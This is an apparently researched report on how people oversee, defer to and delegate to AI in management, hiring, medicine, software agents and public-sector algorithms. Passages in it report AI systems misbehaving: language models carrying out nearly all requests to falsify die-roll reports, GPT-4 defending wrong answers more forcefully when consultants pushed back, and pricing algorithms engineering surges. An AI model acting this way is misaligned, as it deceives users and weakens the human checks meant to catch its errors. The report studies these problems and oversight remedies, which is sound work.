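The task was also narrower than real recruitment. Recruiters normally weigh many qualities, and they may know things about a job that no AI does, which would make their checks more valuable. But because the task was narrow, Dell'Acqua had a right answer for every applicant, which few hiring studies have.

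### How often people catch a language model's mistakes

Dell'Acqua's AIs were prediction algorithms. Most recent experiments use language models, which can also explain a wrong answer fluently. These experiments usually don't compare a better model with a worse one, so they show how well people catch mistakes but not whether people become less careful as AI improves.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. In their reasoning experiments, mentioned earlier, a chatbot based on GPT-4o answered questions, sometimes correctly and sometimes with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

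In the first study, with 359 people, participants without AI got 45.8 percent of questions right. Participants with AI got 71.0 percent right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They were also more confident in their answers than the group without AI (77 versus 65 on a 100-point scale), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

Participants who consulted the chatbot accepted about 80 percent of its wrong answers, but it probably misled them less often than that. Most of them would probably have missed many of these questions anyway, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one they were likely to think of themselves. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm.

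Among participants who used the chatbot, the odds of following its wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the task, so relying on the chatbot could also have raised participants' trust.

Their third study, with 450 people, tested whether money and feedback would make people more careful. Half the participants got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, this raised the share of its wrong answers they rejected from 20.0 to 42.3 percent. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart. But people given money and feedback still got only 45.5 percent of questions right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 percent without the chatbot.

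Professionals also miss mistakes, particularly when something seems to support the AI. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone, and then showed them a language model's answer with the sources it cited. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

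This comparison doesn't prove that citations caused physicians to defer, because Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random. Physicians who were already convinced by the answer may have judged its source more favorably. The comparison does suggest that a reviewer can check a source carefully and still end up with the wrong answer.

Experience reduces the harm from wrong AI suggestions but doesn't prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. The study had no group that saw mistakes from the start, so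 we can't tell how much of the fall came from the AI's good record.

Language models can also increase the effort of checking, which Dell'Acqua's model holds fixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. A manager can compare a sales forecast with last month's sales, but to check a summary of 20 interviews she may have to read the transcripts. If she asks the language model to confirm its answer, she may get more argument than evidence. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to validate GPT-4's output. GPT-4 defended its answers more intensely when they pushed back harder.

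### What recruiters said about checking in 2025

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 US recruiters, held between September and December 2025, about their use of generative AI. Most felt they still made the hiring decisions. But they often used AI to write the job description, interview questions and scoring rubric, and to summarise the interviews, and many rarely checked its output.

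One recruiter said she didn't need to double-check her AI filter's choices because she trusted them. Another used an AI agent that approved 15 percent of applicants, and she moved them on to interviews "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and had told the agent what to do. A third said people very rarely went back to the interview transcripts behind the AI's summaries.

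A director of recruitment said his team ranked candidates inappropriately because they used an AI-written rubric without noticing that the seventh item didn't belong there. Nobody had reviewed the rubric the way they would review a decision, because they hadn't thought of it as one.

These accounts suggest a different reason for carelessness from the one in Dell'Acqua's model. Several recruiters didn't think their AI was especially good. One said it was sometimes helpful and sometimes not, but that she used it all the time. These recruiters seem to have checked little because the tasks looked minor, they were short of time or their companies wanted them to use more AI. If so, improving the AI may not be what makes people stop checking, and a mediocre AI won't necessarily keep them alert.

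The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people through LinkedIn and interviewed 19 of them, plus three they found in other ways. All 22 had used generative AI in hiring. The researchers also didn't measure how many mistakes the recruiters missed.

### Does checking still help once the AI is better than the reviewer?

A person with AI often does better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone. This was true of Dell'Acqua's recruiters, discussed earlier, and of the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues. The counts published in the physician study imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 percent. After seeing its answers, the physicians were right in 608. They would have made 36 fewer mistakes by accepting every answer.

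*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. In another trial, by Goh and colleagues (2025), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than those without it, but took longer. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the physicians with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so reviewers today will more often be checking a model that outperforms them.

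A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI on average can still improve on its decisions if she checks the right cases. In the version of Dell'Acqua's model where checks are 90 percent accurate, an AI with a precision of 5 is right 96.9 percent of the time. If the reviewer decided every case herself, accuracy would fall to 90 percent. She instead checks only the 3 percent of cases where the AI's confidence is lowest, which raises joint accuracy to 97.9 percent. This works because the AI's score indicates where it is likely to be wrong, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's.

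*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports experiments in which people rated the accuracy of factual statements. By the last round, practised raters were right 82.7 percent of the time without help. Combining their ratings with the AI's according to confidence raised accuracy to 90.3 percent, higher than either people or AI achieved alone. But showing raters the AI's judgements and confidence while they worked no longer helped, and the fullest version of this assistance made them less accurate.

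The likely reason is that people who see the AI's answer start to repeat its mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. When people saw the AI's top two answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had got right. On the questions it had got wrong, where a human check was most needed, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

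Once an AI is better than a manager at a task, she may therefore add little by checking whether its recommendations look right. She adds more when she judges the doubtful cases before seeing the AI's answer, or when she has information the AI lacks.

### Does long reliance weaken the skill that checking needs?

People who miss an AI's mistakes may have lost the ability to spot them, or they may still have that ability but not be using it. Most of the experiments above are too short to show a loss of skill. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more than twice as many wrong answers when they were given money and feedback, so many of them evidently could spot the mistakes when they tried.

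Shaw and Nave's results also allow a rough check on whether a single session with AI makes people less accurate without it. In their second and third studies, everyone answered one question without AI at a random point. Participants who had no time limit, payment or feedback got this question right 46.9 percent of the time in one study and 42.4 percent in the other, compared with 45.8 percent for people in the first study who never had the chatbot. These were different groups of people, but there is no sign of a large immediate drop in accuracy.

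The closest evidence to a measured loss of skill over a longer period comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025) as evidence that physicians who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopy (examining the inside of the body with a camera) can become worse at diagnosis without it. Endoscopy depends on constant visual practice, so a manager's skill at judging applicants or budgets might fade more slowly, or hardly at all.

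The evidence on recruiters is all self-reported. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that with AI-written screening questions she was "just reading from a prompter" and would know more if someone had trained her properly. A junior recruiter was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she worried that she would be unable to do her job without it. Others had learned from AI, including one who had picked up Excel formulas from ChatGPT and could now write some of them herself. Nobody tested these recruiters with and without AI, so we don't know whether they had become worse at assessing candidates.

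Junior recruiters are a particular worry because some of them may never acquire the skill. A senior recruiter who stops reading résumés can still draw on years of having read them, but someone who starts her career with AI summaries may have nothing to compare the next summary with. With practice, the raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* improved their unassisted accuracy from 75.1 to 82.7 percent between the first round and the last.

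For managers, the argument is still conjecture. A theoretical paper by Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues, as summarised by the University of Bath, describes "epistemic de-skilling", in which managers gradually lose judgement because they hand too much of their thinking to generative AI. Lindebaum and colleagues expect this mostly under intense time pressure. They expect the opposite in workplaces where managers must justify their decisions, because a manager who has to explain something that the AI can't will need to think it through herself. To test this, researchers would need to follow managers who use AI and managers who don't for months or years, then give both groups the same decisions to make without AI.

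## When do managers hand a decision over to AI, and what changes when they do?

Companies mostly delegate decisions to AI where a mistake does little damage. How much a person delegates also depends on her habits, how well she knows her own abilities, and the software's default settings. After delegating, she sees fewer of the AI's individual decisions. In experiments, people were much more likely to make a machine cheat for them when they could give it a goal instead of exact instructions.

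A manager who delegates to AI has to judge a whole class of decisions before the AI has made any of them, whereas one who takes its advice can judge each recommendation separately. Suppose an online shop's AI decides which customers get refunds, and that checking a decision costs €2 in staff time and catches every mistake (the figures are hypothetical). On small orders, the AI is wrong 4 percent of the time and a mistake costs €30, so mistakes cost an average of €1.20 per unchecked decision, less than the check. On large orders, it is wrong only 1 percent of the time, but a mistake costs €600, so the average is €6. The manager should delegate the small orders and keep checking the large ones, even though the AI is more accurate on the large ones.

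In this calculation, the manager's trust in the AI is her estimate of its error rate. Delegation makes that estimate harder to correct, because she no longer looks at each decision. If customers discover a new kind of false claim that the AI accepts, it will keep paying such claims until somebody notices the cost.

### Why a firm might not give authority to the better chooser

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model a firm that must decide whether a manager or an AI makes the final choice of project. The best project for the firm pays it *B* and the manager *βb*. The best project for the manager pays her *b* and the firm *αB*. Both *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean that the firm's and the manager's interests are more closely aligned. Another project pays nothing, and another is disastrous, so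 nobody wants to choose blindly.

The AI discovers what the projects are worth with probability *E*, at no cost, and picks the firm's favourite. The manager discovers it with probability *e*, which depends on how hard she works, and picks her own favourite. Whoever lacks authority can still make a suggestion, which the other side accepts if it has found nothing itself. The firm's expected payoff is therefore:

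- If the manager decides: *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*
- If the AI decides: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

If the manager worked equally hard regardless of who decided, the firm would do better to let the AI decide, because it picks the firm's preferred option whenever both it and the manager know the options. But her effort depends on who decides. When the AI decides, her discoveries matter only if it has found nothing, so they are worth (1 − *E*)*b* to her. When she decides, they are worth (1 − *Eβ*)*b*, because she can use them to replace the AI's choice with one she prefers.

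Take an AI that discovers the answer half the time (*E* = 0.5). Let *B* and *b* be 1, *α* be 0.9 and *β* be 0.2, and let effort cost the manager *e*²/2. She then raises her effort until *e* equals the value of a discovery, which is 0.9 if she decides and 0.5 if the AI does. The firm gets:

- If the manager decides: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86
- If the AI decides: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.725

The firm should leave the decision with the manager, although the AI would make the better choice whenever both knew the options. It gives up a little on each choice to keep her investigating. The same calculation for other AIs gives:

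| AI's chance of finding the answer | Manager's effort if she decides | Firm's payoff | Manager's effort if the AI decides | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.860 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| 70% | 0.86 | 0.872 | 0.30 | 0.781 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.910 | 0.05 | 0.952 |

The AI should take over once its chance of finding the answer passes about 89 percent. (For this cost function, the paper prints a shortcut that would always favour the AI. The shortcut has a ratio upside down, so the figures here come directly from the payoffs.)

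In Athey and colleagues' model, as in Dell'Acqua's, people work less as the AI improves, but in Athey and colleagues' model losing authority reduces their effort further. Everyone in that model knows how good the AI is, so a firm can withhold authority from a good AI without distrusting it.

The result depends on the manager disliking the AI's choices. With the 50 percent AI, if the option it chose gave her more than about 88 percent of the benefit of her own preferred option, she would put in less effort and the firm would do better to let the AI decide. A manager who wants exactly what the firm wants has less reason to compete with an AI that also chooses what the firm wants.

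Athey and colleagues also conclude that, because a good AI reduces the manager's effort, a firm may prefer one that is less reliable than it could be, or one biased toward options she strongly dislikes, so that she works to avoid them. In the example, the firm would get 0.90 with no AI, more than the 0.86 it gets with the 50 percent AI. That comparison overstates how well the manager does alone, because the simple cost function makes her certain to find the answer when she works without AI. The model also leaves out bonuses for careful work, which seem a more sensible way to motivate a manager than giving her a worse AI.

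### People often delegate the wrong cases

A manager can keep the cases she is sure about and pass the rest to AI, instead of delegating a whole class of decisions. This should work well, because passing on a case she would have got wrong can't make the result worse. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), a working paper that became a journal article in 2022, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested whether people can delegate this way.

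In the two main experiments, 902 participants chose one of ten labels for each photograph of an animal or everyday object, with 13 example pictures per label. Some participants could pass photographs to an image-recognition AI, and in another condition the AI passed photographs to people.

Fügener and colleagues found that people and AI together outperformed the AI alone only when the AI delegated to people. The AI benefited even when those people were not very good at the task. When people delegated to the AI, the combination was no better than the AI alone. Teaching people a good rule for delegating helped only slightly, although they tried to follow it. They showed little or no bias against the AI, but delegated poorly because they didn't know which photographs they were likely to get wrong.

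An invented example shows how much the results of delegation can depend on whether a manager knows which cases she can handle. She gets 70 of 100 cases right, an AI gets 80 percent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she knows exactly which 70 she can handle, she keeps those and passes on the other 30, of which the AI gets 24 right, for a total of 94. If her certainty tells her nothing about which cases she will get right, she still keeps 70 but gets only 49 of them right. With the AI's 24, the total is 73, compared with 80 if the AI decided every case.

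In the second case, the manager judged the AI correctly but still delegated badly. Trusting it more or less wouldn't help her choose which cases to handle herself. A company could instead have the AI send her its low-confidence cases, as discussed earlier.

Sorting photographs is very different from managing, and participants in the main experiments got no feedback. A manager who sees results promptly might learn where she goes wrong, but experience alone may not be enough. Fügener and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training barely improved people's knowledge of their own abilities, and others in which experts knew their own abilities less well than novices did.

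### How much involvement helped sales forecasters

A company can also hand over some steps of a decision and keep others. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, compared three degrees of human involvement at a multinational consumer-goods supplier. The supplier forecast demand from one of China's largest online retailers with a machine-learning system that used past sales, planned promotions and the retailer's own forecasts.

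Revilla and colleagues randomly assigned each of 1,888 products to one of three forecasting arrangements for 50 weeks. Each forecast had six steps. The system completed all six by itself for 873 products. For another 746, human forecasters could intervene at the two main steps, where the system estimated each region's share of demand and weighed the supplier's forecast against the retailer's. For the remaining 269, forecasters worked with the system at all six steps. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience in online retail.

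| Average forecast error | System alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products, 2 weeks ahead | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New products, 13 weeks ahead | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| Established products, 2 weeks ahead | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| Established products, 13 weeks ahead | 159% | 135% | 78% |

For products launched in the previous six months, involving people at all six steps more than doubled the forecast error, while involving them at two steps made no clear difference compared with leaving the system alone. For established products, involving people reduced the error. Two steps worked best for forecasting the next fortnight and all six for the next quarter, so the supplier could sensibly use different arrangements for the same shampoo.

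These results seem to contradict the car-parts experiments described earlier, in which people helped most on new products. This may be because the car-parts buyers heard from manufacturers which new parts were selling, while this system already received the retailer's forecasts and promotion plans. Revilla and colleagues also argue that people who have only a short sales history tend to see patterns in noise. If both explanations are right, managers need to know more than whether a product is new to decide whether to delegate its forecast.

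The comparison uses only forecasts from the final week, in April 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic may have made sales unusually hard to predict. The figures for new products with full human involvement are also imprecise, as the 199 percent has a standard error of 50 points. The paper's description of the 13-week measure suggests that it could be the forecast divided by actual demand, which would make 100 percent a perfect score. On that reading, forecasts for established products were 59 percent too high when the system worked alone and 22 percent too low when people were involved at every step, so full involvement would still be more accurate.

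### Giving a machine a goal instead of instructions

A manager who delegates to AI can tell it what she wants by writing exact rules, supplying examples to copy, or setting a target and leaving the method to the AI. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) found that people behaved much less honestly when they could be vague about what they wanted.

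The participants were online workers who rolled a die ten times in private and earned as many US cents as the number reported for each roll. They could therefore make money by reporting a higher number than they had rolled. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways:

| Who reports the rolls | What the participant does | Honest participants |
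|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Says which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picks one of three datasets: honest, sometimes inflated, or always 6 | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral discomfort of cheating. To cheat with rules, a person has to write something like "if I roll a 2, report a 6". With the dial, she can ask for profit without spelling out the lie. Honesty also fell by about 20 points when people wrote rules, which the researchers had not expected because rules leave little room for deniability.

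A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. The researchers expected the vaguer methods to attract more people, but about half delegated whichever method they were given. Those who did were about as dishonest as in the first study. People evidently didn't delegate to get cover for cheating, but many cheated when they did delegate.

Participants who used the dial may look more dishonest than they meant to be. The only way to earn more from a private die roll is to misreport it, but some participants may have turned the dial toward profit without thinking that through. A profit target in business is even less of a request to cheat, because there are usually honest ways to raise profit.

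A manager who gives an AI only a target hasn't specified which methods are acceptable, and she can't tell from the resulting number which method it used. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-sharing algorithms that directed drivers to relocate to create artificial price surges, and a rent-setting algorithm involved in unlawful price-fixing. A manager who asks a pricing system only for the highest margin could get similar behavior without intending it. She can reduce the risk by setting limits along with the target and checking how the system meets it.

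People who gave instructions in ordinary language were more honest than those who used the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents. Only about a quarter asked for any cheating, roughly the same share as among people who wrote exact rules, and there was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. Managers who write instructions for a language model may therefore behave more like the people who wrote rules than those who used the dial, unless their instructions do little more than set a target.

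Many of the 975 people who played human agents refused requests to cheat fully, even though they were paid to comply. Three language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) carried out 98 percent of such requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 percent. A manager who replaces an employee with an AI can thus lose someone who would have objected. Adding a line to the participant's instructions that explicitly forbade false reports reduced cheating more than general reminders about fairness did. These models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. Still, Köbis and colleagues found that the three newer models in the study responded less to such warnings than GPT-4 did.

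We can't say how large these effects would be among managers. The participants could earn at most 60 cents, and they had no colleagues, customers or careers to worry about. A manager has more to gain from a dishonest result but also more to lose if someone discovers it.

### How much companies let AI agents do

In 2025 and 2026, companies began to use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and act in other software. An agent might find a fault in a website, rewrite the code and put the new version online. Managers have to decide which of these actions need a person's approval.

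Managers were cautious at first about handing decisions to AI agents. Fortune (2025) describes a July 2025 survey by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services of 603 business and technology leaders. Of these, 43 percent trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39 percent restricted them to supervised or less important work. Workato and Amazon Web Services, which both sell related products, sponsored the survey.

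A year later, VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked companies whether they let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone. The share that allowed this for some changes or were working toward it within a year fell from 75 percent in July 2026 to 56 percent in August, Plumb reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026). The share was two-thirds in an earlier survey, reported in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026).

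| Survey | Companies in the sample | Allow or are working toward unreviewed changes |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 157 | About 67% |
| July 2026 | 108 | 75% |
| August 2026 | 140 | 56% |

The July and August percentages leave out companies that don't use autonomous agents, but the June percentage may include them. The fall of 19 points isn't enough to show a trend, because the share had risen the month before and each VentureBeat survey reached a different group of readers and panel members who had chosen to take part. With random samples, the fall would be too large to put down to chance (the standard error is about 6 points). The share also fell among people with the final say on buying AI, from 88 to 61 percent, so a change in the proportion of such people doesn't explain the drop, though other differences between the samples could.

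The headline figure also combines current practice with plans. In August, 32 percent of companies with autonomous agents already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24 percent were working toward allowing them, and 42 percent expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future.

Many companies were prepared to delegate to automated tests they didn't fully trust. Only 5 percent fully trusted such tests of their agents in June, and 13 percent did in July. According to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the rise came mainly from companies that had not yet seen an agent pass its tests and then fail a customer. Yet companies that had been through such a failure were the most likely to remove people from the process. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) puts their share at 85 percent.

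Companies that had bad experiences with agents trusted them less but went on to delegate more. A likelier explanation than the bad experiences themselves is that companies using agents most heavily have the most failures and are also the most committed to automation. They may also think they have fixed whatever went wrong. Either way, a survey of trust would have poorly predicted which companies were about to delegate more.

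Leaders expect AI agents to do much more on their own. In Deloitte's survey *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61 percent expected most agents in use to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. Deloitte is a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI.

### What people stop approving as they gain experience

The best records of how people use agents come from software development. Developers who supervise a coding agent are often not managers, but like managers, they set the task, decide what the agent can do without asking, and answer for the result.

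Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of continuous work), compared with 5 percent among users with around 10 sessions.

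Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but interruptions would probably rise even if people were paying less attention overall, because users who no longer approve each action have to interrupt the agent to stop it, when before they could refuse approval. People also interrupt for reasons other than oversight. About a third of interruptions supplied missing information or corrections, and 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The comparison may also be misleading because people who dislike handing over control are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

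On Anthropic's wider service for software developers, people had some involvement in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones. This goes against the usual advice to supervise difficult work more closely. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes longer, and the people who attempt them may have more experience with agents.

Claude Code's users push back when a decision seems important enough. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approve 97 percent of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes. A manager might similarly question an agent's plan for a marketing campaign and then approve each purchase with little scrutiny. Most individual actions are harmless, so the 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

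Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and wanted to justify the change. The testers were working in a practice environment, with nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in this test, which matters because a system that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Even so, the testers missed so many dangerous commands that their approval evidently provided little protection.

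In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. Users on those plans who never change their settings therefore delegate both the work and much of the checking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an automatic result of its capability, and for many users the supplier now makes that decision unless they make it themselves.

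People also become more lenient toward agents' finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. They also wrote 22 percent fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects didn't rise over the period.

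Yu and colleagues think reviewers probably got used to approving and inspected the code less. But the agents were updated during those months, and if their code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. The study didn't measure the code's quality, so it can't show whether reviewers became careless or were right to trust the agents more.

How much people delegate to AI seems to depend more on the person than on the work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that how much independence they gave agents varied much more between developers than between activities. If managers are similar, a company that lets each manager set their own rules will get very different levels of supervision for the same task.

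Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An agent can delete data or read a password while producing good code, so reviewing the code won't catch everything. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the survey can't show this. Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two-thirds of the responses, mostly because people had answered too quickly, and the remaining sample doesn't represent developers in general.

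Over half the answers to a question about what would persuade developers to delegate more called for agents with firm limits, or for actions that people can see or undo. These features make delegation safer even if the AI gets no better at the task. A manager might reasonably let an agent issue refunds that the shop can cancel within a week, but insist on approving payments that the shop can't recover.

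## Does the right to overrule an AI keep oversight real?

The right to overrule an AI is useful only if the person who holds it can recognise a mistake and correct it without getting into trouble. Advisers in Polish job centres had this right, but their workload, and sometimes their managers, made it hard to use. Laws that require human oversight, including the EU's, have the same weakness unless employers check that reviewers catch mistakes.

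### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, every job centre in Poland had to use an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups. Critics had complained that the previous system left too much to staff discretion, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*. According to GISWatch, staff using the new system interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8 and used the scores to choose a group.

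A person's group determined what help they could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that about a third of the unemployed were in the group that supposedly lacked "employment potential", which excluded them from most programmes. They could not appeal, so their main protection was the adviser's power to change the result.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025). Advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when or how to overrule the algorithm. Its output also made it hard to judge whether a result fitted the person in front of them. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes to its results because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The research institute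 HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

The number of overrides is a poor measure of trust when staff have little time to justify them or aren't allowed to make them. Suppose an adviser thinks the algorithm has put 30 of 100 people in the wrong group, but has time to justify only two changes. The log will show 98 percent agreement, when she agreed with only 70 percent of the results. If her manager bans changes, it will show 100 percent even if she thinks the algorithm is worthless.

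Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research focused on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on automated systems. In Poland, she found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all influenced how advisers supervised the algorithm. The distinction matters when an employer chooses a remedy, because a course on the dangers of overreliance might help an adviser who believes the algorithm too readily, but not one whose manager forbids her to change the result.

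AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the government decided to scrap the system by December 2019, after criticism from outside the job centres by campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog.

### Spanish police and the 95 percent

VioGén is a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool, but thinks it also raises the question of whether officers were exercising any judgement of their own. The agreement rate can't show whether they were, as with the hiring logs discussed earlier.

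It would help to know what officers would have decided without the recommendation. Suppose an officer's own assessment matches VioGén's in 80 of 100 cases, and she agrees with it in 95 after seeing the recommendation. She must have adopted VioGén's assessment in at least 15 of the 20 cases where they differed. If her own assessment had matched in 94 cases, the system would have made hardly any difference to her decisions, and the 95 percent agreement rate would be much less worrying.

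Even then, somebody has to find out whether she was right to defer to the AI. This is especially hard with violence, because the police act on the assessment. If VioGén rates a woman's risk as high and no violence follows after the police protect her, the rating may have been a false alarm or the protection may have worked. Experts could reassess a sample of files without seeing the rating, although they would make mistakes too.

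Another way is to plant errors. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list for EU institutions, includes regular tests of how people decide without the system, and simulated errors with a record of how quickly and accurately people respond. The EDPS limits these simulations to situations where they won't harm anyone, which for VioGén would presumably mean practice files. The test also needs many errors. An officer who catches 5 out of 10 could have a true detection rate from about 19 to 81 percent, while catching 50 out of 100 narrows the range to roughly 40 to 60 percent. The practice files should also include correct recommendations, since an officer who rejects everything will catch every error.

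An easier check is to count overrides. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* recommends picking three workflows and counting the documented cases in the past six months where a person overruled the AI. A count of zero is a good reason to investigate, but many companies couldn't do the count. Kaan Esendemir, an enterprise architect interviewed for the article, says companies usually record the final outcome but don't always record that somebody disagreed with the system.

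Making the number of overrides a target would be a mistake, because a reviewer who overrules a good AI at random to look independent will mostly overturn correct recommendations, as the careless manager did in the hiring example. The EDPS checklist gives override frequency as an example of a performance measure, alongside the rate at which people detect errors. The detection rate is a much better measure, though it takes more work to collect.

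### What the EDPS asks of organisations

The EDPS's 2025 paper offers no legal interpretation, so its recommendations are advice rather than binding requirements. It calls oversight meaningful only if the person's involvement improves the decisions. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues:

- The system gives the reviewer a way to intervene and override it.
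- She has the information she needs to understand and evaluate its decisions.
- She has agency, meaning that she is really able to overrule it when appropriate.
- She has "fitting intentions", meaning that she wants to reduce the risks to the people affected.

Polish advisers formally met the first condition but often lacked the information and agency. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, did not meet the fourth condition. The scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees had the power to stop a wrong notice, but management's targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them.

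The EDPS puts most of the responsibility for meeting these conditions on organisations. It says they should give reviewers enough time and decent working conditions, and train them on cases where the system has failed. Reviewers should be able to overrule the system without fearing consequences from their employer. After a serious mistake, the organisation should look for the underlying cause instead of blaming the last person who approved the decision. The EDPS checklist adds workload limits and a right to halt the whole system without reprisals.

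Some of the measures are meant to keep people alert when errors are rare. In airport security, Threat Image Projection inserts fake images of weapons and other threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, then shows the screener whether she caught them. A company could similarly insert fake recommendations to approve an invoice or reject an applicant, as long as it removes them before anyone acts on them.

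When there are too many decisions to review, the EDPS accepts checking a sample, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. But a reviewer who samples decisions after they take effect may find a mistake only once it has done harm, and people whose cases weren't sampled may never learn that a mistake harmed them.

An experiment that the EDPS describes suggests that time and training may not be enough. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, some from an AI that was not, and the rest received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A reviewer with plenty of time may still approve a biased decision if it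 serves the company's interests.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

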